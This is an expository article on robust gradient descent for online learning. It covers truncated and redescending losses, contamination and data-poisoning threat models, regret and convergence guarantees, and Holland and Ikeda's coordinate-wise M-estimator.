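# Robust gradient descent with truncated losses against outliers and poisoned examples in online learning

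## How one training example can move an online learner

Robust gradient descent is a family of methods for training a model so that no single example can change it very much. Ordinary gradient descent has no such limit. With the usual squared loss, an error of a thousand units moves the model a thousand times as far as an error of one unit, other things equal. This weakness matters most in online learning, where the model updates after each new example or small batch. Spam filters, malware detectors and systems that predict clicks on advertisements can all learn this way. Their examples come straight from the outside world, so a broken sensor or a hostile user can directly affect training.

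An outlier is an example whose error or gradient is far larger than usual, whether by accident or by design. A poisoned example is one that somebody has inserted or altered to harm or steer the learner. Many outliers are not poisoned, and a poisoned example can look ordinary, which is much of what makes the problem hard.

### The update rule

A model of the kind discussed here consists of a list of numbers, its weights w. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction: the worse the prediction, the higher the loss. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(w), lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss on that example. The step size η, also known as the learning rate, sets how long the step is. In round t the learner predicts with its current weights wₜ, receives the right answer, and updates:

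wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℓₜ(wₜ)

This is online gradient descent. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) credits its online form to Zinkevich. If the weights must stay inside a permitted region and a step takes them outside it, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest permitted point.

Training on a fixed dataset is similar in form but leaves much more room for repair, because the whole dataset is available from the start. An engineer can go through it many times, compare examples, delete the suspicious ones and train again from scratch. In online learning, as Orabona (2019) stresses in *Online Learning*, there is one stream and no second run over it, not even to choose a better step size. The learner keeps only a summary of the past, in this case the current weights, so once a bad example has changed them, only later examples can undo its effect. Hu and Duan (2026), in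 *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, work under the same restriction with whole datasets, where a model trains on a sequence of them and loses access to each when the next arrives.

### One bad observation in numbers

Suppose the learner uses a single weight w to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. Each observation y gives the loss (w − y)²/2, whose gradient is w − y. The step size is 0.1, and w is already at the correct value, 0.

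Now one observation y = 1000 arrives. The gradient is 0 − 1000 = −1000, and the update gives w = 0 + 0.1 × 1000 = 100. Every later observation is clean and equals 0, so each update multiplies w by 0.9, giving 90, 81, 72.9 and so on. After 43 clean observations w is 1.08, and the 44th brings it to 0.97, so the learner needs 44 clean observations to get back within 1 of the true value. The losses on those 44 rounds add up to about 26,300, and they would have been zero without the bad example.

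A smaller step size is a poor remedy. With η = 0.01, the bad observation moves w only to 10, and the total loss on clean rounds drops to about 2,500. But each clean observation now removes just one per cent of the error, so w needs 230 of them to fall below 1, and the learner is ten times slower to follow real changes. No fixed step size limits the damage, because the displacement is η times y and y can be any size. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, make the general point that even one corrupted update can displace the weights arbitrarily far.

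Restricting w to a bounded region limits how far one example can move it. If w had to stay between −10 and 10, the bad observation would leave it at 10 and recovery would take 22 rounds. But this requires knowing the right region beforehand, and Orabona remarks that the assumption of a bounded region is false in most machine learning applications.

An online learner's estimate also depends on the order of the examples. A fixed dataset of 44 zeros and one bad observation of 1000 has an average of 22.2 in any order, but the online learner finishes at 0.97 if the bad observation comes first and at 100 if it comes last.

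An outlier does further harm to learners that set their step size from past gradients. According to *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021), a large gradient shrinks the effective step for all later examples. A standard choice is a step proportional to one over the square root of the sum of all squared gradient lengths. After 100 gradients of length 1, the square root is 10. A single gradient of length 1000 raises it to about 1000, which makes the step about a hundred times shorter. Because the sum can only grow, the step never recovers, and later examples can barely correct the error the outlier caused.

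### Regret

Online learners are usually judged by regret, which is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed weights u, chosen with the whole stream in view. In symbols, regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u). Orabona introduces it through a guessing game in which an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 each round and the player's loss is the squared error of the guess. The player does well if regret grows more slowly than T, because the average excess loss per round then tends to zero. This is possible even when the adversary chooses the numbers to do harm. For convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), online gradient descent with a suitable step size keeps regret below D·L·√T, where D is the width of the permitted region and L is the length of the longest gradient. In the guessing game no gradient exceeds 2, but in a stream where one outlier raises L from 1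 to 1000, the bound on regret over the whole stream becomes a thousand times larger. Outliers also distort the fixed weights that the learner is compared with. Over the 45 rounds of the example, the best fixed weight is 22.2, although the true value is 0. Van Erven and colleagues therefore count only the rounds that are not outliers, and call the result robust regret.

### Four kinds of bad data

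Papers on robustness make different assumptions about where bad data come from, and a guarantee that holds under one assumption may provide no protection under another.

Heavy tails are the mildest case. Nobody tampers with the data, but the distribution produces very large values too often for the average to be reliable. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) describes this model as a relaxation of the classical assumption of something like a bell curve, because the data need only a few finite moments, such as a finite variance. The extreme values are genuine, so discarding them can bias the estimate. But keeping them in a plain average weakens its error guarantee at high confidence. For n observations with standard deviation σ and a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, the best general guarantee for the average is an error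 of about 32 σ/√n. The best estimators achieve about 3.6 σ/√n, up to a constant factor.

In Huber's contamination model, each example comes from the distribution of interest D with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution N with probability ε, the contamination fraction. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) write this mixture as D′ = (1 − ε)D + εN in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*. In the classical version, N does not depend on the clean examples, and chance determines which examples come from it. With ε = 0.01, a thousand rounds contain ten bad examples on average and sometimes twenty. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that no estimator can keep its expected error finite when the true mean may lie anywhere, because there is a tiny probability that every example is bad. Guarantees in this model therefore hold with high probability rather than on average.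 *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) adapts the model to streams by letting both distributions change from round to round, as long as the contaminated share never exceeds ε. It also allows the clean data to have heavy tails.

The third kind does not use probability. It assumes that at most k of the T rounds are corrupt, but these can be any rounds and the corruption can be arbitrarily large. This is the setting of van Erven and colleagues. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, compare two measures of corruption. One counts the rounds in which the gradient the learner receives differs from the true one. The other adds up the sizes of the differences, in units of a bound G on the true gradients. With G = 1, a single error of size 1000 gives a count of 1 and a sum of 1000. An error of 0.01 in each of a thousand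 rounds gives a count of 1000 and a sum of 10.

A corrupted gradient can do damage without being large. In one of Zhang and Cutkosky's simulations, a learner had to find the value 1 under the loss |w − 1| over 400 rounds, and they reversed the sign of the gradient in 20 of these. Each reversed gradient was the same length as a correct one, yet the weight moved away exponentially fast. This learner was designed to let its weights grow quickly so that it could reach distant targets. Plain gradient descent with a step of 0.1 would have moved by at most 2 over those 20 rounds, so the result applies more to learners with unbounded, fast-growing weights than to online learning in general.

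The last case is a poisoner who knows the learner. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assume that the attacker knows the entire stream in order, the training algorithm, its settings and any defence in use, and can alter up to K examples. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but they justify it by arguing that secrecy is a bad defence and that attackers can often work out a system's parameters from outside. Their learner also forces every incoming example into a bounded region before using it, which rules out crude attacks like y = 1000. The poisoner must therefore use examples of permitted size, and the later discussion of attacks covers how much damage these can do. Hu and Duan distinguish poison that merely adds noise around the right answer from poison that shifts the answer itself in a consistent direction, which matters for any defence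 based on size.

The attacker's goal also matters. In Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online setting, only the final model counts, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream and then deploys it. In the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout, and the attacker tries to do harm over the whole stream. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) assumes that the semi-online attacker knows the stream in advance and may insert examples anywhere, while the fully online attacker knows only what has arrived so far, may insert examples only at positions fixed beforehand, and aims to raise the loss on the clean examples.

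A single observation of y = 1000 can damage either the total loss or the final model, depending on when it arrives. In the last of 45 rounds, it adds no loss on the clean examples but leaves the final model at 100. If it arrives in the first round instead, it adds about 26,300 to the loss on the clean examples, but the final model is nearly correct. Regret analysis bounds total loss, so it gives little protection to someone who cares only about the final model. With that limitation, a guarantee against k arbitrary rounds covers a poisoner who alters at most k rounds, whereas a guarantee for heavy tails does not.

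### Where a defence can act

Haddock and colleagues sort existing defences into three overlapping groups: those that select or reweight examples, those that estimate the gradient robustly, and those that bound one example's influence through its loss or its update. For an online learner, it helps to treat the loss and the update separately, which gives four places where a defence can limit influence.

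A defence can first change the loss. If the learner uses the absolute error |w − y| instead of the square, the gradient has size 1 however large the error is, and y = 1000 moves w by 0.1 instead of 100. When several examples arrive together, a defence can also change how the learner estimates the gradient. With ten observations at 0 and one at 1000, the average gradient still moves w from 0 to 9.1, while the median gradient leaves it at 0. A third option is to limit each update. If any gradient longer than 5 is shortened to that length, w moves by 0.5. Finally, the learner can skip the observation and stay at 0, but it will then also skip correct observations if the true value really has jumped to 1000. A learner can also skip observations according to their source. Chaudhuri and colleagues study data from sources of known and unequal reliability, and find that for some basic problems an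 estimator does almost as well when it ignores every source above a certain corruption rate.

The best-known method called robust gradient descent, from Holland and Ikeda's *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (2017), replaces the average gradient with an estimate that softly truncates extreme values. They designed it for heavy-tailed data in batches, with no attacker and no stream. A single machine holds n independent examples from one distribution and recomputes all n gradients at the current weights in every step. The method assumes that these gradients have bounded variance. Holland and Ikeda say that it adapts to random subsamples for big problems, but those subsamples come from data that the machine has already stored.

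Using such a method against poisoned examples in a stream is therefore an extension that needs its own justification. Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that any deterministic estimator that is robust to an adversary is also robust to heavy tails, but that the converse is false. Some estimators that are optimal for heavy tails fail under attack, even when the task is only to estimate a mean in many dimensions. Success on heavy-tailed data therefore does not show that an estimator is safe against poisoning, although the result does not establish that Holland and Ikeda's estimator in particular is unsafe. Online learning adds another difficulty because the learner receives only one new gradient per round. It can judge whether that gradient is unusually large only by comparing it with earlier ones, which it computed at older weights and some of which may have come from the attacker.

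## Loss functions that limit the pull of large errors

The observation of 1000 in the earlier example did so much damage because the gradient of the squared loss is as large as the error. Some other losses have gradients that stop growing, or fall back towards zero, as the error grows. Switching to one of them changes a single line of the algorithm. Whether an error is large depends on the dispersion scale, an estimate of the normal spread of the errors. For now, we assume that the learner knows this scale and that it equals 1.

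### Penalties, psi functions and truncation factors

Let r be the residual, which is the right answer minus the prediction. Each loss attaches a penalty ρ(r) to it. The derivative of the penalty, ψ(r), is the psi function, and it gives the strength with which an error of size r pulls on the estimate. For a learner that uses a single weight w as its prediction of y, the residual is y − w and the update is

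wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η ψ(rₜ)

The squared penalty r²/2 has ψ(r) = r, which gives the ordinary gradient descent update. Using another loss multiplies the gradient in that update by the truncation factor ψ(r)/r. Statisticians usually call this factor a weight, and *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) gives Huber's version as min(1, k/|r|). An estimate that minimises the sum of such penalties over a dataset is called an M-estimator.

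The formulas below are for r ≥ 0. A negative error of the same size has the same penalty and an equal pull in the opposite direction. The tuning constant c sets the threshold.

| Loss | Penalty ρ(r) | Psi function ψ(r) | Truncation factor ψ(r)/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 | r | 1 |
| Absolute | r | 1 | 1/r |
| Huber | r²/2 up to c, then cr − c²/2 | r up to c, then c | 1 up to c, then c/r |
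| Cauchy | (c²/2) log(1 + r²/c²) | r/(1 + r²/c²) | 1/(1 + r²/c²) |
| Welsch | (c²/2)(1 − exp(−r²/c²)) | r exp(−r²/c²) | exp(−r²/c²) |
| Tukey biweight | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) up to c, then c²/6 | r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | (1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 |

The factor is between 0 and 1 in every row except the absolute loss, where it exceeds 1 for errors smaller than 1. With the usual constants, the pulls at four error sizes are as follows.

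| Loss and constant | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 1000 | Largest pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1000 | no limit |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, 1.345 | 1 | 1.345 | 1.345 | 1.345 | 1.345 |
| Cauchy, 2.385 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.006 | 1.19 |
| Welsch, 2.985 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Tukey, 4.685 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |

With a step size of 0.1, an observation of 1000 moves the learner from 0 to 100 under the squared loss, to 0.13 under Huber's loss, and to 0.0006 under the Cauchy loss. Under Tukey's loss, the learner stays at 0.

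### What truncation costs on clean data

Truncation discards some information even when the data contain no outliers. Statisticians usually measure this by the robust estimate's efficiency relative to least squares when the errors are normal. An efficiency of 95% means that the robust estimate needs about 5% more observations to match the accuracy of least squares. The efficiency is (E ψ′(r))² / E ψ(r)², where ψ is the derivative of the loss and E is the average over a standard normal r.

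The constants in the table come from this criterion. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Yu, Yao and Bai (2014) give 1.345 for Huber and 4.685 for Tukey as the constants for 95% efficiency, and the corresponding values for Cauchy and Welsch are 2.385 and 2.985. The absolute loss has no constant to tune, but its efficiency is 0.64, so it needs about 57% more data. Smaller constants make Tukey's loss more resistant but less efficient, with 3.88 giving 90% efficiency, 3.44 giving 85% and 3.14 giving 80%. Yu and colleagues recommend 3.44 in practice if the fit starts from a robust initial estimate.

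The two 95% thresholds are far apart because the losses use them differently. Huber's loss caps the pull of every error larger than 1.345, which includes about 18% of normally distributed errors. Only about three in a million such errors exceed Tukey's threshold of 4.685, but Tukey's loss weakens the pull of errors well below it. At r = 3, its truncation factor is already down to 0.35.

### Logarithmic truncation for heavy tails

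A threshold of one or two standard deviations suits a bell curve with some bad data mixed in. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, had a different aim, which was to estimate the mean of a distribution about which one knows only that its variance is finite. He allows any non-decreasing psi function that satisfies

−log(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ log(1 + x + x²/2)

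The widest choice of ψ is log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0. It grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The narrowest choice is constant at log 2 for x ≥ 1. The estimate θ solves Σ ψ(α(Yᵢ − θ)) = 0, where a smaller α means less truncation.

The logarithm has a purpose. Since e raised to the power ψ(x) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, its average is finite whenever the variance is. Exponential inequalities, which give strong guarantees at high confidence, therefore apply to the truncated values even when they fail for the raw ones. With a suitable α, Catoni proves that the error exceeds

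√( 2v log(1/δ) / (n − 2 log(1/δ)) )

with probability at most 2δ, where v is the variance. For 1000 observations and a failure rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 3.9 σ/√n, about an eighth of the earlier figure for the plain average.

Catoni stresses that estimating the mean is a different task from classical robust statistics, which may replace the mean with another central value. Huber's estimate, for example, differs from the mean on skewed data. To stay close to the mean, Catoni truncates much less. One of his recommended settings is α = √(2/(nv)), which is 0.14 for 100 observations with variance 1. An observation 3 units from the current estimate then pulls with strength 2.93, one 10 units away with strength 8.7, and one 1000 units away with strength 65.

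Catoni's estimate gives extreme values too much influence when those values are false. Among 99 zeros, a single observation of 1000 shifts it by about 0.66, compared with 0.014 for Huber's estimate and 10 for the plain average. Its dependence on n is also awkward in a stream, because the learner has to decide how many examples to average over before it can set α. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) concerns how closely such estimates follow a normal distribution.

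### Convex or redescending

Huber's loss is convex, and its pull levels off as errors grow. The Cauchy, Welsch and Tukey losses are redescending, which means their pull falls back towards zero for very large errors. Choosing between these two kinds of loss matters more in practice than choosing a formula within either kind.

Suppose that 80% of examples equal 0, the true value, and the other 20% lie infinitely far to the right. Under Huber's loss each outlier pulls with strength 1.345, and each clean example pulls back with strength w as long as w is below 1.345. The learner settles where the two balance, apart from small fluctuations from step to step:

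0.8 w = 0.2 × 1.345, so w = 0.34

Moving the outliers farther away does not shift w any further, but they never stop pulling on it, and more data from the same source will not remove the resulting error. If the clean examples follow a standard normal distribution around 0, w settles at 0.42. The absolute loss does a little better in this case, at 0.32, which partly offsets its low efficiency. Once outliers outnumber clean examples, the clean examples can no longer balance their pull, and w grows without limit.

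Tukey's loss gives the outliers no pull, so a learner that starts at 0 stays at 0. If it starts at w = 10, every clean residual is −10, which is beyond the cutoff of 4.685, so the clean examples have no pull either and the learner never moves. If the outliers sit together at 1000 instead of infinitely far away, the loss has a second, false minimum there, and a learner that starts nearby converges to it.

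The psi function of a convex penalty never decreases, so a psi function that rises and then returns to zero cannot come from a convex penalty. Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, also concludes that redescending estimators are always non-convex, and that they are harder to compute but reject distant outliers completely.

Flat regions are a greater danger online than on a fixed dataset, because the true value may change after a good start. Suppose it jumps from 0 to 10 and all later examples are clean. With a step size of 0.1, the learner gets within 1 of the new value in 22 rounds under the squared loss, 68 under Huber's loss, about 110 under the Cauchy loss and about 37,000 under the Welsch loss. Under Tukey's loss, it never leaves 0. A learner that uses a redescending loss on a stream therefore needs some way to restart.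 If the target can jump, the Cauchy loss is by far the safest of the three redescending losses because its pull fades slowly.

Redescending losses have an advantage only against errors that are obviously too large. Tukey's psi function peaks at r = 2.1, where the pull is 1.34, practically the same as Huber's maximum. An attacker who places poisoned examples about two standard deviations away therefore gets as much pull from each of them under Tukey's loss as under Huber's.

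### Extreme inputs

So far the learner has only estimated a value, without using inputs. In linear regression, the prediction is ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the inputs x multiplied by their weights, and the gradient is −ψ(r) x. A bounded psi function limits ψ(r) but not x. If an example has an input of 1000 and a large error, Huber's loss with a threshold of 1.345 and a step size of 0.1 still moves the weight by 0.1 × 1.345 × 1000 = 134.5.

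Examples with unusual inputs have high leverage, and on a fixed dataset a single one can ruin the whole fit. Take 100 clean examples with x = 1 or x = −1 and y = 0, so that the correct weight is 0. Add one bad example with x = 101, and with y chosen to fit some false weight s exactly. Under Huber's loss the clean examples together pull with a strength of at most 134.5. The bad one can pull with 101 × 1.345 = 135.8, so it wins, and the fitted weight ends within about 0.013 of s, whatever s is. At that point the bad example has a tiny residual and looks like the best-behaved one in the dataset. Yu and colleagues accordingly give every M-estimator with a monotone psi function, including Huber's and the absolute loss, a breakdown point of 1/n in regression, no better than least squares. (The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far.)

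Statisticians have two main ways to fix this. One is to give less weight to examples with extreme inputs. Mallows's version multiplies the pull by √(1 − h), where h runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an example's inputs lie from the rest. For the bad example above, h is 0.99 and the weight is 0.099, so the fit moves only to 0.13. The drawback is that a correct example with x = 101 gets the same weight, although in least squares it would carry as much information as ten thousand ordinary ones. Schweppe's version also adjusts the weight to the size of the residual. Yu and colleagues report that neither version has a breakdown point above 1/(p + 1) for p parameters, so with 99 parameters neither is guaranteed to withstand more than 1% bad data.

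The other repair is to start from a good initial fit. An MM-estimate begins with a crude fit that has a high breakdown point, such as the one that minimises the median squared residual. That fit tolerates nearly half the data being bad, but its efficiency is at most 37%. The method then computes a robust scale from the fit and uses this scale in a redescending M-estimate that starts from the same fit. The final estimate has a breakdown point of one half and 95% efficiency.

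Both repairs use the whole dataset. An online learner could store its first few hundred examples and compute a robust starting point from them, but that would not limit later updates. An attacker who can choose both x and y could send an input of 1000 with a residual of 2.1, and even Tukey's loss would move the weight by 134. An online learner can limit updates directly by capping the length of x or of the whole product ψ(r) x. If no input is longer than B, no update under Huber's loss is longer than ηcB.

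### Guarantees for convex losses

Most theory for stochastic gradient descent on these losses assumes that corruption affects only the answers. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, study the absolute loss, with examples that arrive one at a time from the model

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + e + b

Here w\* is the true weight vector, e is normal noise with standard deviation σ, and b is the corruption, which is nonzero with probability ε. The inputs x are normal with mean zero. The important assumption is that b is independent of x and e, which means the adversary chooses corruptions without looking at the examples it corrupts. Such an adversary is called oblivious. At each step the learner adds or subtracts a multiple of x, depending on the sign of the error, with a step size proportional to 1/√n. It outputs the average of all its weights so far.

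For any ε below 1, the expected squared prediction error of this average falls at the rate

σ²d / ((1 − ε̃)² n)

up to smaller terms and logarithms, where d is the number of inputs. The size of the corruptions does not appear. In its place stands the effective outlier share ε̃ = ε(1 − E exp(−b²/2σ²)), with the average taken over corrupted examples. A corruption of size σ counts as 0.39 of an outlier, and one of size 3σ counts almost fully. If half the examples are grossly corrupted, the error is four times what it would be on clean data. Somebody who could identify and delete every corrupted example would still face twice the error, so the method's extra cost is a factor of two. Whether any method can do better than the square of 1 − ε̃ remained open in their paper.

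The learner finds the truth with 50% outliers here, although 20% displaced it permanently in the earlier example, because the inputs differ. The earlier example had no inputs, which amounts to x = 1 in every round, so all the outliers pushed in the same direction. Here x averages zero and the corruption is independent of it, so the pushes ψ(r) x cancel on average at the true weights. This result is fragile, because an attacker who can see x can match the sign of the corruption to it and make the pushes add up. Pesme and Flammarion state that no method can reach the exact answer against an adversary who inspects the data. The best possible error in that case is of order σ(ε + √(d/n)), and the σε term remains however long the stream runs.

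The 1/n rate is also faster than the 1/√n rate usual for the excess loss when a loss has a kink. Averaged over Gaussian inputs and noise, the absolute loss is smooth. This average is roughly quadratic near the true weights and linear far away, much like Huber's loss, and its curvature near the minimum produces the faster rate. In simulations where corruptions reached 1000, the absolute loss almost matched a learner that had seen only the clean examples. Huber's loss did as well with the best threshold. It was slow when the threshold was five times too large or too small, and the large threshold also made it end at a worse point.

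In *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022) drop the assumption of normal inputs and use Huber's loss. They assume that inputs have length at most 1, that the noise is at most σ and that the true weights have length at most D. They set the threshold R to 6D + σ, high enough that the loss never truncates a clean example. If the inputs average zero, the excess prediction error after T examples is at most RD/((1 − ε)√T). If the inputs vary in every direction, with variance at least ρ, the squared distance to the true weights is also bounded, by 72R²/((1 − ε)²ρ²T). This second result doesn't require inputs that average zero, because the learner can estimate their mean from the stream and subtract it, which increases the bound by only a logarithmic factor. They later extend the analysis to inputs and noise with thin tails.

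The task can be impossible if the inputs don't vary. In the paper's example, x is always 1, the true weight is either 1 or −1, and the adversary flips the sign of y in half of the rounds. Both weights produce the same stream of evenly mixed 1s and −1s, so no learner can tell which one is true.

These bounds are more informative about rates than about practical accuracy. The paper's experiment used five inputs, each with a variance of about 0.017, and noise of at most 0.1. With 1% corruption, the bound falls below 4, the largest possible squared distance within the permitted region, only after about 2.5 million examples. The experimental results were much better than the bound guarantees, and the Huber learner that centred its inputs beat both the uncentred Huber learner and the squared loss.

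*A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to heavy-tailed noise. It allows noise and corruption with infinite variance, as long as their means are finite, and inputs with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The inputs must still average zero, and the corruption must still be independent of them. For Huber's loss and its smooth variants, steps that shrink like 1/n give a squared error of order 1/n. If the loss is twice differentiable and the learner averages its weights, the leading term of the bound is d/n times E ψ²/(E ψ′)², the inverse of the efficiency ratio above, computed on the noise and corruption together. So the efficiency of an M-estimator on a fixed dataset carries over to a learner that sees each example only once.

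Zhang, Huo and colleagues also treat constant step sizes, which an online learner needs to follow changes. The weights then settle geometrically fast into a steady pattern of fluctuation. For smooth losses, the centre of that pattern can differ from the true weights by an amount proportional to the step size. The leading part of this bias vanishes when the inputs are symmetric around zero. For skewed inputs, one can cancel it by running two learners, with steps η and 2η, and subtracting the second's average weights from twice the first's. Simulations over ten billion steps confirmed this. The corruption in those runs was a constant 0.01, so they test robustness to heavy tails much more than to poisoning.

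Some recent work relaxes the assumption of an oblivious adversary, whose corruptions are independent of the data. *Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise* (2026) considers a stream of linear equations, some of them corrupted, and a learner that compares each error with a quantile of the errors in a small subsample. It derives the highest corruption level the learner can tolerate, both for an oblivious adversary and under Massart noise. Under Massart noise, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected equations, but the corrupted values may depend on the data.

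### Guarantees for redescending losses

Non-convex losses can have false minima, which the theory mostly handles by assuming that there are few outliers or that the learner is already close to the true solution. *Learning with Non-Convex Truncated Losses by SGD* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) passes any ordinary loss ℓ through a truncation function, such as α log(1 + ℓ/α), which multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 + ℓ/α). Applied to the squared error, this gives the Cauchy loss with c² = α. The construction needs only the value of the loss, so it also works outside regression.

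They prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches a point where the expected squared gradient is at most κ² after a number of steps of order 1/κ⁴, so halving the target gradient takes up to sixteen times as many steps. Such a stationary point may be a false minimum or lie on a plateau like the one at w = 10. They also bound the distance from a stationary point to the true weights by a quantity of order √(αd log d / n), plus smaller terms. This bound assumes that the point is already within a given distance of the true weights and that few noise values are large compared with √α. As long as the noise meets that condition, stronger truncation gives a smaller bound, and the noise may grow with the size of the dataset.

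Truncation improved the results in every experiment. On a dataset of 506 house prices, half of them used for training, it reduced a linear model's mean squared test error from 66.4 to 23.9. It also improved a neural network's sales forecasts. Xu and colleagues' algorithm draws its examples at random from a fixed dataset, and they chose α by cross-validation, which requires training repeatedly on stored data. A learner that makes a single pass over a stream has to set α some other way.

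*Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions that rule out false minima in linear regression when a share ε of the errors comes from an arbitrary distribution. Unlike in the oblivious model, that distribution may depend on the inputs. The analysis restricts the weights to a ball of radius R₀ and assumes a smooth psi function, symmetric clean noise, and thin-tailed inputs that average zero and vary in every direction. With unlimited data, every stationary point lies within a distance r₁ = C₁ε/(1 − ε) of the true weights. Within a distance r₂ = C₂ − C₃ε of the true weights, the loss is bowl-shaped and has at most one stationary point. As ε grows, r₁ increases and r₂ shrinks. If 2r₁ < r₂ and the dataset is large enough, there is exactly one stationary point, and gradient descent finds it from any start. Its error is of order ε +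 √(p log n / n) for p parameters and n examples, which is close to the best possible.

This theorem requires, among other things, that the clean examples exert some average pull at every distance. The learner stuck at w = 10 does not contradict it, because clean values that all equal 0 exert no pull at that distance under Tukey's loss. Clean values with normal noise meet the condition, but only barely, because their average pull at a great distance is tiny.

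Zhang, Mei and colleagues ran gradient descent from 20 random starting points in simulations with the Welsch loss, 200 examples and ten inputs. All the runs reached the same point with up to 10% outliers, but they could end at different points with more. A wide threshold, equivalent to c = 4.5 in the table above, kept the average error low even with 40% outliers. A narrower one, c = 2.6, which truncates more strongly, worked with up to 20% outliers and then failed badly. The researchers attributed this partly to the algorithm no longer finding the best minimum.

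The simulations are better evidence here than the theorem's constants. For the Welsch loss, the paper gives an explicit formula in a related setting, with uniformly distributed inputs and an added penalty that favours sparse weights. The formula contains an exponential in R₀². With the simulation's radius of 10, the wider threshold, and inputs and noise of unit size, that exponential is about e⁹⁷, and the guarantee would cover only contamination fractions far below one in 10⁴⁰. The exponential shrinks very quickly as the permitted region gets smaller, so the theorem is informative mainly when the answer's location is already roughly known.

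## Estimating a scale and truncating the gradient coordinate by coordinate

Changing the loss limits each example's influence, but it can also change which solution is optimal, and someone has to supply a dispersion scale. Holland and Ikeda's robust gradient descent keeps the original loss, replaces each coordinate of the average gradient with an M-estimate, and computes the scale from the same gradients.

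### One iteration

Suppose the learner stores n examples and has d weights. Each iteration has five steps, and steps 2 to 4 treat one coordinate at a time.

1. Compute the gradient of every example's loss at the current weights. In a given coordinate, this yields n numbers g₁, …, gₙ.
2. Estimate their dispersion scale. With γ as the average of the n numbers, find the σ̂ that solves Σ χ((gᵢ − γ)/σ̂) = 0, where χ(u) = u²/(1 + u²) − c and c ≈ 0.34.
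3. Set the truncation level s = σ̂ √(n / log(2/δ)), where δ is the failure rate that the user will accept.
4. Find the θ that solves Σ ψ((gᵢ − θ)/s) = 0, where ψ(u) = 2 arctan(eᵘ) − π/2.
5. Collect the values of θ for all coordinates in a vector, multiply it by the step size and subtract the result from the weights.

Step 2 measures spread from the average γ, called the pivot. The fraction u²/(1 + u²) is 0 for a value at the pivot and approaches 1 for distant values, so a value a million scales away counts hardly more than one ten scales away. The constant c is the average of this fraction over a standard normal distribution, which makes σ̂ match the standard deviation when the gradients are normally distributed. The algorithm finds σ̂ by starting from a guess and repeatedly multiplying σ̂² by the average fraction divided by c.

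Step 4 also repeats an update, adding the average of s ψ((gᵢ − θ)/s) to θ until θ stops changing. Gaïffas and Merad (2022) found in *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent* that fewer than ten repetitions usually suffice.

This psi function has slope 1 at zero and levels off at ±π/2, so no gradient can pull on θ with a strength above 1.57 s. For 500 examples and δ = 0.05, s is 11.6 σ̂. A gradient 3 scales from θ then pulls with strength 2.97, one 10 scales away with strength 8.96, and one 1000 scales away with strength 18.3. Truncation is therefore light, as in Catoni's estimate of a mean. A very large s turns θ into the plain average, and a very small s turns it into the median. (Gaïffas and Merad state this relation the wrong way round.)

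### Where the truncation level comes from

The formula for s balances two errors. Let g be the true mean gradient in one coordinate, at fixed weights, and let v be the variance. Holland and Ikeda prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|θ − g| ≤ 2 ( C v/s + s log(2/δ)/n )

provided that n and s are large enough. The term C v/s bounds the bias from truncating genuine large values, and it shrinks as s grows. The other term bounds the random error, which grows with s because extreme values then have more influence. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

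s = √( C n v / log(2/δ) )

Replacing v with σ̂² and leaving out the constant C gives step 3. Holland and Ikeda show that C = 2 is large enough for their psi function. A direct calculation shows that C = 1/2, Catoni's value, is also enough. With an accurate scale, the error is then at most 3 σ √(log(2/δ)/n).

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the plain average by σ/√(nδ). Catoni showed that the plain average cannot have a better dependence on δ if we assume only finite variance. The two guarantees compare as follows, in units of σ/√n.

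| Failure rate δ | Plain average | M-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 1000 | 32 | 8.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1000 | 11.4 |

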